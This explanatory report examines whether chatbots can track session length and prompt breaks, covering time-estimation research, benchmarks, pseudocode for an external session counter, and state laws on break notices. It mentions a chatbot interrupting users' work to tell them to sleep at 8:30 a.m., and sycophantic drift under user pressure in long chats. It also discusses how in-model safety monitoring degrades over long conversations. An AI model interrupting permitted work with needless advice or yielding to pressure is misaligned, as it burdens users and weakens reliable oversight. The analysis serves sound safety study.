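A model can't calculate how long the user has been there from an exact token count alone. A rule about taking breaks may be stated in hours, and converting tokens into hours requires a rate, such as seconds per token. That rate is fairly steady while the model writes, but it can vary more than a thousandfold during the user's turns, which include typing, reading, and time away for meals and sleep.

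### The Token-Time Hypothesis

According to Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the length of a text how much time has passed. They call this the Token-Time Hypothesis. It uses one conversion rate for the user's input and another for the model's output:

input time = input tokens × seconds per input token

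output time = output tokens × seconds per output token

Claude Fable 5 generates about 65 tokens a second, so its output rate is about 0.015 seconds per token. Wang and colleagues treat this rate as roughly constant. The input rate has no typical value. A user who spends ten minutes writing a 20-token question takes 30 seconds per token, while one who pastes a 5,000-token document in two seconds takes 0.0004 seconds per token.

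Even a model's output rate is steady only within one setup. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some companies also offer the same model at more than one speed. Prompts don't normally include any of this information, so a model has to guess the rate to convert its own tokens into seconds.

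### The same 20,000 tokens in 40 minutes or three days

Suppose a chat has 20 exchanges, each with a 40-token question and a 960-token answer, or 20,000 tokens in total. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, simulated users who read about 238 words a minute and typically type about 37. At those speeds, a user who skims the answers could finish this chat in about 40 minutes, while another might read every word but spread the chat over three days.

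| | Fast chat | Three days with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model writing | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| User typing | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| User reading | 20 minutes (a third of each answer) | 60 minutes (all of it) |
| Time away | None | Almost 71 hours |
| Total | About 40 minutes | 72 hours |
| Average time per token | 0.12 seconds | 13 seconds |

If the messages are the same, the model has to give both users the same estimate. A guess of one hour would be 50% too high for the first user and too low by a factor of 72 for the second. The model can best estimate its own writing time, but that accounts for only five minutes of either conversation.

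Even a correct total can mislead. The second user's chat has lasted 72 hours, but the user spent less than an hour and a half on it. To distinguish this from one continuous session, the model would need to know when every message arrived, not only the first.

### Judging which reply took longer

Wang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 300 pairs of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The conversations in each pair had the same user prompt but replies of very different lengths. The researchers asked six open models which reply had taken longer to generate, and told them that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer reply was the right answer.

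Other versions of the test included token counts or timestamps. Some of the timestamps were misleading and showed the longer reply finishing in less time. In those cases, the right answer was the shorter reply, because its recorded time was longer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No cues | Token counts | Misleading timestamps | Misleading timestamps and token counts |
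|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B Llama version) | 87.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

So the models associated longer text with more time, even without a hint. The two small models did badly when the timestamps contradicted the text length. Adding accurate token counts made every model without built-in reasoning do much worse. Those models seem to have relied on the token count when they should have used the timestamps. The two reasoning models, in the bottom rows of the table, rarely made this mistake.

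The test is much easier than estimating the length of a session because it requires only a comparison. A model can succeed without knowing whether a reply took five seconds or five minutes. The test also leaves out the user's time, which made up most of both chats in the example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but better reasoning can't determine how much time passed when the text contains no evidence of it.

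Wang and colleagues' other two experiments are weaker evidence of a sense of time. In one, they added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to test questions. Replies became about 5 to 11% shorter on average, depending on the set of questions, with little loss of accuracy. But the researchers acknowledge that the models may simply associate "quick" with "brief". In the other, a model played a game in which it had to reach a hidden bomb before it went off, and every token of reasoning used up time. Some models reasoned less as the deadline approached, but the game showed them the remaining seconds at every step.

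### Estimating the duration of their own work

Models do much worse when they have to give an actual duration. Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and asked for estimates in seconds. Before starting, GPT-5 typically guessed about six times too high and GPT-4o nearly four times. After finishing, GPT-5 came closer, estimating 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, but GPT-4o did worse, estimating 42 seconds for tasks that took 8.

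The models may have been judging how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs of tasks, the one labeled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two. Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no experience of how long their own work takes.

Newer models can estimate elapsed time well if the context contains clock readings. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had spent on 23 tasks they had just finished. With the full record, Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit time cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two models.

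Much of that error came from ten short science questions. On the remaining tasks, which involved using software, the typical factor without time cues was between 1.4 and 2.0. An agent working alone leaves a fairly informative record, because it works without long breaks and each step takes time. In an earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, researchers found a correlation of 0.91 between the number of visible events and the running time. In Codex it was only 0.52. A chat with a person is harder to time because the pauses between messages can be any length.

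A model can also know the time and still use it badly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents to work on tasks for a set period and let them check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. A session monitor could make the same mistake if it looked up the current time without a record of when the session began.

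### Deadlines in a negotiation

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether models would use a rate they were given for converting words into time. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with a deadline of four, five or six minutes. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and both copies knew this rule. A typical negotiation of about 630 words would use up 4.2 minutes, so the copies could have estimated the elapsed time by counting words.

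The agents mostly failed to adapt to the deadline. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only 4% of negotiations ended in a deal when the agents were told the deadline once, at the start. When the software also showed the seconds remaining at each turn, 32% ended in a deal. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time under a limit of five to nine messages with no clock, so it could negotiate quickly.

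In a later experiment, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

| Model | Deadline given once | Told to track time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The instruction helped two of the models, which suggests that they could make a useful estimate but didn't do so unprompted. However, the researchers counted deals and didn't measure how accurate the estimates were. A reminder that the deadline was approaching, with no figures, produced more deals than the countdown did, so some of the benefit may come from a sense of urgency rather than better information.

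### What timestamps add

If every message carries the time it was sent, a model can subtract the first time from the last instead of converting tokens into hours, and large gaps show when the user was away. Current models are good at this arithmetic. *Before You Continue* (2026) asked 13 models directly how much time had passed or remained in everyday conversations, and counted an answer as correct if it was within two minutes or 5% of the true figure, whichever was larger. On average, the models were right 92.4% of the time. Ten scored above 95%, while the much older GPT-4o mini scored 52.1%.

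Using timestamps without being asked is harder. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had looked something up earlier and the user then asked a related question. The agent had to decide whether to rely on the old result or look it up again. They made three versions of each conversation, which differed only in the time before the last question. For a stock price, the gap averaged three seconds, three minutes or three hours. For an airline's baggage rules, it averaged three minutes, three days or three months.

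People judged what the agent should do in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always used the tool would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, averaging 50%, the same as guessing.

The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. Given timestamps, most models used the tool more often, whether or not people thought the old result was still good. Stating the gap directly, as in "2 minutes passed", raised scores by at most a few points, so subtraction wasn't the main problem. Timestamps appeared in less than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning.

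The models also looked things up more often in conversations with more turns, whether the last gap was about three minutes or about three days. They may have used the number of turns as a substitute for elapsed time, which would make a quick exchange of 15 messages seem older than a five-message chat resumed after a weekend.

Reminding models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect, while training small open models on people's preferences greatly improved their scores, even on kinds of task not in the training set. The tested models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* that when a user returned to a chat after weeks away, agents checked the date but often still treated a past appointment as upcoming.

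*Before You Continue* found that the form of the time information also matters. It tested whether models would warn users who were about to break a timed rule, such as a ban on drinking in the two hours before sedation. Models gave a warning in 36.1% of cases when every message had a timestamp, but in 18.6% when they had only the current time and the time of the earlier event, even though those two times were enough to work out the answer.

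According to the same study, widely used chat products don't attach a time to each message, and at most put the current date or time in the system prompt. The model can't work out the length of the session from that without also knowing when it started. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes a more experimental approach, which is to pass the elapsed seconds into the network through a channel separate from the text.

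### Clues in the user's own words

Users sometimes mention the time themselves. A message such as "I've been up all night" can reveal time that passed without adding tokens to the conversation. But the user may have spent the night working on something else and opened the chat five minutes ago. "We've been at this for six hours" is a more direct statement of the conversation's length, though people can misjudge time too.

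Two remarks together can be more useful than one. If a user starts with "just had lunch" and later writes "I should really go to bed", the chat has probably been open for at least several hours. The model still can't tell whether the user was there throughout or whether both remarks came on the same day.

Models can use such clues. *Before You Continue* replaced the timestamps in some conversations with a remark such as "Slept the night through, had breakfast". In 39 matched cases for each model, the rate of warnings fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 41.4%. But the researchers had chosen remarks for which a panel of models agreed on the time implied, and ordinary remarks are often vaguer. Remarks can also disappear in compaction, since a summary of the work may leave out a comment about lunch. A user absorbed in a conversation may never mention the time.

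## Whether a model can monitor its own session length

The simplest way to catch an over-long session would be to have the model monitor it, since the model already processes every message in its context before each reply. Nobody would have to build or pay for a second system, or let one read the user's messages. Self-monitoring would also work for people who run a downloaded model on their own computer, where there may be no other software to track the session.

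### The case for self-monitoring

Unlike a counter, a model can also use the content of the conversation. Suppose two people have each sent 60 messages over four hours. One has nearly finished repairing a spreadsheet. The other has asked a dozen times, in slightly different words, whether a friend is angry with them. A counter would show the same totals for both. A model could let the first person continue and suggest that the second stop chatting and call the friend. It could also wait for a good time to mention a break, such as after finishing a formula.

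Models do sometimes intervene. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. They invented a user called Lee, whose curiosity about living in a simulation grew into delusion over 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 urged Lee to log off. It may have been reacting to what Lee wrote rather than to the length of the chat, but the result for the user would be the same.

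The argument that a model can monitor its own session length needs five premises:

1. The whole session is in the model's view.
2. The model can work out the session's length from what it sees.
3. The model knows what length is too long.
4. The model acts on this without a request from the user.
5. The model stays reliable as the session grows.

If any one of these five premises fails badly for a model, the other four can't make up for it. But the premises don't have to hold perfectly, since a reminder at exchange 55 is about as good as one at exchange 50.

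### What the model can see and measure

The model's context holds the whole session only until compaction, trimming or a new chat removes part of it. Larger context windows delay this. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, a million-token window holds about 500 exchanges, or about 33 hours of chatting at four minutes each. Most single chats would fit if the product lets the window fill up, but a larger window doesn't restore earlier chats.

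Working out a conversation's length is harder, because models count and estimate it badly and can't tell from the text alone how many hours have passed. But a reminder needs only a rough figure. A current model can probably distinguish a chat of five exchanges from one of 200, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### Where "too long" comes from

Even a model that counts exchanges perfectly can't tell from the count alone whether the user should stop. An adult translating a contract may need 300 exchanges, while a 13-year-old who is up past midnight may need to stop after 20. The transcript doesn't contain a limit unless someone wrote one into it.

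"Too long" can also mean either that the session is bad for the user, who is losing sleep or putting off a difficult phone call, or that it has gone on so long that the model's answers are getting worse. The first limit depends on the person and the second on the model and the task, so they could easily be hundreds of exchanges apart.

Training can give a model a general attitude to long sessions. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) quotes the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behavior, under which Claude should "pay attention to user wellbeing" and avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself". The quoted lines don't define "excessive", and no single limit on session length would suit everyone.

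So people have to set the limit, and some already do. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) says that parents who link their account to a teenager's can choose times when ChatGPT is unavailable. For a self-monitoring model, the developer could add one sentence to the system prompt, such as "Suggest a break after 50 exchanges." This premise is therefore the easiest of the five to repair, provided the limit is in a unit the model can measure, which rules out hours for a model without a clock.

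### Acting without a request

A model may have accurate information about both the session limit and the current session length and still keep answering questions. The best evidence on this comes from *Before You Continue*, which introduced the Temporal Action Safety in Conversation (TASC) benchmark. Each test conversation contains an earlier event, a timing rule for that event, and a later request that doesn't mention the rule.

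In one example, a patient has an appointment at 11:30 for a tooth extraction under sedation. The model has already explained that clear fluids are allowed only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The cutoff passed 35 minutes earlier, so the model should tell the patient not to drink it, but Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

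The researchers produced 3,418 inputs from 128 templates, on everyday matters such as medicines, drying paint and stored food. They tested 13 models under three conditions:

- **A, duration question:** the user asks directly how much time has passed or remains.
- **B, ordinary request:** the user asks about something else, as in the example of the water.
- **C, time supplied:** the user makes the same ordinary request, but the system prompt gives the current time and the time since the event.

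A model counted as catching a violation only if it identified the conflict and changed its advice; mentioning the time was not enough. The test also included many requests that complied with the rule, often narrowly, so a model couldn't do well by warning about every request. The table gives percentages for some of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | Duration questions right | Violations caught | False alarms |
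|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 47.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0 | 47.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.6 | 38.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.1 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Average of 13 models | 92.4 | 30.5 | 2.0 |

Although the models could usually work out the time when asked, they caught only 30.5% of the violations. Only Claude Opus 5 caught more than half, but it also gave the most false alarms, so part of its lead comes from warning more readily. Higher stakes helped only a little. The models caught 35.5% of violations involving medication, medical procedures and emergencies, compared with 21.9% of harmless ones, such as leaving cold brew coffee to steep too long.

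These averages compare different sets of inputs, so the researchers also wrote 33 scenarios and ran each under all three conditions. This gave 428 complete combinations of a model and a scenario. The models got the duration right in 364 of them, but missed the violation in 226 of those 364 (62.1%) when the user made an ordinary request. Across all 428, the models missed 286 violations under condition B. When given the time, they caught 131 of these (45.8%). On matched inputs from the main set, they caught only 20.1% of the violations they had missed.

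In 107 of the 428 combinations, the model gave the right duration when asked, had the time in its prompt under condition C, and still missed the violation both times. Claude Opus 5 caught all 33 violations without this help. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because other language models did most of the scoring and a human checker agreed with them only moderately on the main set.

TASC tests timing rules, not session length, so its percentages don't apply to session limits. A session limit is easier in some ways, because the same rule applies throughout the conversation and a model that fails to apply it at exchange 50 can still do so at exchange 51, whereas TASC scores a single reply. But most TASC inputs include timestamps or other clues to the time, and the longest conversation has only 21 messages. A model monitoring its own session would have to work out the length with fewer clues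 and over many more turns.

The gap between working out a figure and using it probably carries over to session length, because in both cases the model has to apply a rule about time or length while the user is asking about something else. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave agents timestamps, and TriggerBench found one with facts from earlier in a chat.

In TASC, the catch rate fell from 19.2% to 12.9% when eight exchanges of small talk separated the rule from the request, although two exchanges made little difference. Without any time information, the models asked how much time had passed in only 3.7% of the cases that called for it. A model without a clock could ask the user how long they had been chatting, but it seems few would.

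### Telling people to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning

Models can also act unasked when they shouldn't. In the spring of 2026, many users reported that Claude had interrupted their work to tell them to rest. According to Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026), Claude advised one of them at 8:30 in the morning to rest and resume "in the morning". Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. He told users that Claude sometimes told him to go to bed during the day too, but that the advice was useful when it was right.

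Nobody has established the cause. Some users suspect it comes from Claude's training to care for their wellbeing. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating a pattern from the many books in its training data that mention sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI lab, suggested that a model might start saying goodnight when its context window is nearly full. If so, Claude would be reacting to the conversation's length, measured by how full the window is rather than by the user's hours, much as Devin did when it hurried to finish.

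False alarms also add up if a model checks after every message. Claude Opus 5 warned needlessly in 7% of the TASC cases where the user had kept to the rule. A model with a 7% chance of a needless warning at each reply would give at least one in about three quarters of 20-reply chats:

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The true figure would probably be lower, since most of those cases were deliberately close to the limit. But even rare false alarms can lead users to ignore the reminder.

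### How accuracy changes over many turns

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A model monitoring its own session length depends on a similar kind of trained response, and needs it to work late in a long conversation, when such training may have degraded.

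Performance on ordinary tasks can also suffer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behavior in chatbots, cites research in which models did 39% worse on average when the instructions for a task arrived over several turns. Some of that loss could come from getting information in pieces, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length.

In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept the information the same and changed the number of turns. They gave models written commentary on a basketball or ice hockey game, either in one turn or split over 10 or 20 turns, and then asked about the statistics for part of the game. Of 19 models, 18 scored lower with 20 turns than with one, typically by about nine points out of 100. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high reasoning setting, fell from 86 to 31. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 90 to 94.

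In another comparison, Yang and colleagues presented the same records either as a 20-turn dialogue or as one continuous text. The dialogue format lowered the scores of 13 of the 19 models, typically by about four points, though OpenAI's o1 lost 18 points. The researchers suggest that the markers between turns draw attention away from the content, and they saw this in a small Qwen model. The models tested are now old, and Gemini's results show that the loss isn't inevitable.

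*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. The test conversations ran for 100 turns, and each turn changed a set of figures and asked a question about them. For example, the user might say that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, then ask how many it now holds. An ordinary program calculated the correct answers. The models tested were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

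With the full conversation in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It also fell in conversations where the questions never got harder, with models answering 10 to 14% of questions correctly from turn 21 onward. When the models received a short, correct summary of the current figures in place of the conversation, they answered 82 to 86% correctly.

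The summary removed the long text, the need to keep updating the figures, and the model's own earlier mistakes all at once. In a separate experiment with 48 short math problems, Şenol removed only the model's earlier replies from the conversation. GPT-4o mini solved 90% of the problems without them and 69% with them. So a model's earlier replies can make its later answers less accurate, even within nine turns.

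Neither experiment used a strong current model. Şenol also tried the newer Gemma 4 31B, but it did too well on the hardest available questions to be useful in the test. Keeping a stock ledger is a stricter task than noticing that a chat has gone on for long. The rapid collapse therefore shows how far accuracy can fall in weaker models, but it doesn't show how soon a current chatbot would stop noticing the length of a session.

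Peart (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested newer models on conversations about distress. Working with three mental health support workers, Peart compared conversations that revealed the same warning signs either all at once or gradually, across more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it fell short of the standard in 13% of conversations when the signs were spread out. This weakens one of the main arguments for self-monitoring, because reading the content helps only if the model can put together clues from many messages.

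### The common-cause problem

A model becomes less reliable as a conversation grows, which could also make it worse at noticing how long the conversation has run. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a machine and its safeguard, as when a flood stops a power station's pumps and its backup generators.

This undermines the usual remedy of checking more often. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of noticing an over-long session each time it checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that it notices at least once in ten tries is

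1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

But if the model fails to notice how long the session has run because the conversation is distracting it, the same distraction may affect the next check. In the worst case, if one check fails, all ten do, and the chance of noticing is no higher than the 30% for a single check.

Tests made up mostly of short chats are misleading. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 chats run too long. A model that flags 15 of those 50 and none of the other 950 is right 96.5% of the time, yet it misses 70% of the chats that run too long. A developer would have to test the model on long chats and report those results separately.

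Şenol's results suggest that a model's replies can look fine even as its performance declines, so the model may not be able to detect the decline from their quality. The study tracked three measures that don't require knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often repeated attempts agree, coherence is how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, and stability is how similar the wording of repeated attempts is. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores, where 1 is the highest possible.

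| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, while coherence barely changed and stability rose. Consistency also fell, but slowly, and long after most of the accuracy was lost. A model with a wrong figure for the warehouse can still reason sensibly from that figure and reach the same wrong answer every time.

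A single conversation also gives a monitor little to go on. Şenol calculated how far accuracy must fall before a monitor can detect it, even if the monitor knows which answers are right. Suppose it tracks the share of correct answers over the last W turns in each of m conversations, and accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs a fall of at least

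(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) measures how much individual results vary before the fall, and σ₁ is the same quantity for p₁. With one conversation of 20 turns and a starting accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable fall is about 24 percentage points, to 56%. With 18 conversations, it is about 5 points. A company can pool conversations, but a model replying to one user has only that conversation and no list of right answers.

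The user can also be part of the common cause. *EUDAIMONIA* cites evidence that models often adopt a user's view under sustained pressure, and a user who doesn't want to stop has many turns to apply that pressure. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also cites research in which models drifted from their usual assistant character in long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

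A 300-turn chat should be easier to recognize as long than a 60-turn one, so the evidence of length gets stronger even as the model gets less reliable. A model that has lost track of a stock ledger may still be able to recognize that it has been discussing crates for a very long time. No published study appears to have measured how the ability to notice session length changes as a session grows, so the common-cause problem is a good reason for doubt but has not been shown to cause failures.

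### Better models

In the study with Lee, the newer models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant remained safe over more than 100 turns, while the older GPT-4o did not. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, argued that companies' models differ in this because of engineering choices, not a flaw in the technology.

OpenAI has also reported steady gains since its warning in August 2025, though it used different tests each time:

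- OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put reliability at over 95% in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.
- OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others.
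- In October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

A model that answers safely 99% of the time may still fail during a long session. If lapses were independent, a conversation with 50 responses of the kind tested would have a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no lapses. At 86%, the chance would be less than 0.1%, so the improvement is large. But these tests measure whether a model answers safely, and a model could pass them all without noticing that a chat had lasted five hours.

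More capable models still can't see messages that have left the context, or tell the time without a clock. OpenAI deals with warning signs spread over several chats by having a separate model write short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use later. This may work well, but the chat model is no longer monitoring itself.

### Training a model to notice

Developers could train a model for this task. *Before You Continue* calls for training that rewards models for checking time rules before they give advice, and Cheng and colleagues' small models improved greatly after training on people's preferences about elapsed time. Session length would suit this kind of training because software can count the exchanges in a conversation and determine when a reminder is due. The training would need to include very long conversations, or the model might learn to notice length only in conversations short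 enough for it to remain reliable.

It is difficult to train a model to suggest breaks only in long chats. Exame reports that OpenAI trained a playful "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that tended to favor metaphors about fantastic creatures. The habit spread to users who had never chosen that personality, and one of them counted more than 20 mentions of goblins in a single conversation. A habit of suggesting breaks could spread in the same way, and the model could more often tell users to go to bed when it is morning. To prevent this, the training would also have to reward the model for not suggesting breaks in chats that haven't reached the limit.

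### Standing instructions to check

A developer who can't retrain a model can instruct it to check the length at intervals, such as after every tenth reply, but the model then has to know which reply is the tenth. In *MARS-Bench*, the system prompt similarly told models to put one tag on their 1st, 5th and 9th replies, another on their 3rd, 7th and 11th, and so on, with no tag on the even-numbered ones. Yang and colleagues found that models often failed to give the right output in the right turn. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65 out of 100 on following instructions, though that score also covered other instructions, such as ending three paragraphs with the same rhyme.

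Checking at every reply avoids that problem, because the model doesn't have to keep track of when a check is due. It would also use few tokens, since a 30-token check in each of 60 exchanges comes to 1,800 tokens, or 1.5% of a 120,000-token chat.

The model could also number its replies. If each reply ends with a line such as "Exchange 41", the model only has to find the latest number and add one, which is much easier than counting every exchange from the start. The number would have to appear in the reply itself, since the software may discard the model's reasoning from earlier turns. It could survive compaction if the software keeps the last few turns word for word or the summary includes the number. A mistake would carry into every later reply, but an error of one or two hardly matters for a reminder at exchange 50.

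Numbering the exchanges would give a model without a counter a usable measure of the current chat's length. After 200 exchanges, when the common-cause problem is at its worst, the model would still have to remember the instruction to number them. The count would also restart at one in every new chat.

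## Counters and clocks outside the model

The program that runs a chat holds the list of messages, so it can count them instead of estimating the chat's length. Each reply comes with a count of input and output tokens, and the server can record when each message was sent. In the 60-exchange chat, a tally kept outside the context would still be correct after compaction.

### A monitor in a dozen lines

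The monitor below uses all three figures. It keeps one record for each account, and its limits are only examples.

```
when a user sends a message:
    now = time on the server
    if this is the first message, or now - last_message > 30 minutes:
        start = now, messages = 0, tokens = 0
    last_message = now
    messages = messages + 1
    get the model's reply
    tokens = tokens + tokens in the new message + tokens in the reply
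    if messages >= 50 or tokens >= 100,000 or now - start >= 3 hours:
        respond, at most once an hour
```

The program resends the whole history with every message, so the monitor adds only the new text each time. By exchange 50 of the example chat, the conversation contains 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed 2.6 million. If a developer added up the processed tokens instead, the 100,000-token alarm would go off at exchange 10. Hidden reasoning can also inflate the count, because Anthropic bills it as output. A model that reasons at length can therefore reach a token limit sooner even if the user sees no more text.

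The 30-minute rule ends a session after 30 minutes without a message. Without the rule, a user who asks one question at night and another at breakfast would have a 12-hour session of two messages. But the rule also resets the session time to zero when a user stops for a 31-minute dinner. A developer could instead add up the gaps between messages and count each gap as at most, say, ten minutes, so the night and the dinner would each add ten minutes to the total.

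### Notices shown to the user

The simplest response is to tell the user that the conversation has run long. ChatGPT began doing this on August 4, 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI wrote that the reminders appear during long sessions and that it would keep adjusting their timing and form. It gave no threshold, so users can't tell whether messages, tokens or minutes trigger the reminder.

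A pop-up like this works even if the model can no longer track the conversation. But the user can dismiss it with one click, and the model may get no signal that it appeared. In that case, if the user asks the model whether to stop, the model has no more information than before.

### Notices the law requires

Several US states now require companion chatbots, systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, to give notices at fixed intervals. California's definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. But it could cover general-purpose chatbots, according to *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the West Coast laws.

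The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to show a notice at least every three hours to users they know are minors. The notice must remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An early draft, summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) covers all users, but its notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human.

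| State | Who gets the notice | How often | Includes a break reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | At the start, then every 3 hours | No |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Yes |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Every 3 hours | Yes |
| Washington, from January 2027 | All users | At the start, then every 3 hours, or every hour for minors | No |

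Other states have chosen similar intervals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as using New York's three-hour interval for all users, and Idaho and Nebraska as using it only for minors. Connecticut has the same intervals as Washington.

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, whose main part is called Adam's Law. It replaces California's three-hour notice with time limits. From July 1, 2027, the default limits for a child are one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also provide usage reminders and repeat the not-human notice during long interactions, but the law sets no interval for either. They must take reasonable measures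 to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks.

The change seems to leave California without a statutory break reminder in the first half of 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* gives January 1, 2027, as the start date of Adam's Law, six months before most of its duties apply. The deletion of the old notice has no later date, so it would take effect in January.

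All these rules depend on a clock, so someone has to decide what stops it. SB 243 applies to "continuing" interactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether a bathroom break of a few minutes would restart the three hours. Adam's Law leaves the same question open because it doesn't define a "single continuous usage session".

### Do notices help?

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in chatbots. The available research covers the other half of California's notice, the reminder that the chatbot is not human. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defended that reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can disrupt a growing attachment.

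A notice that a chatbot is AI may give users little new information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them. Without a label, 98% knew they had talked with a chatbot, compared with 99% in each of the other groups. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

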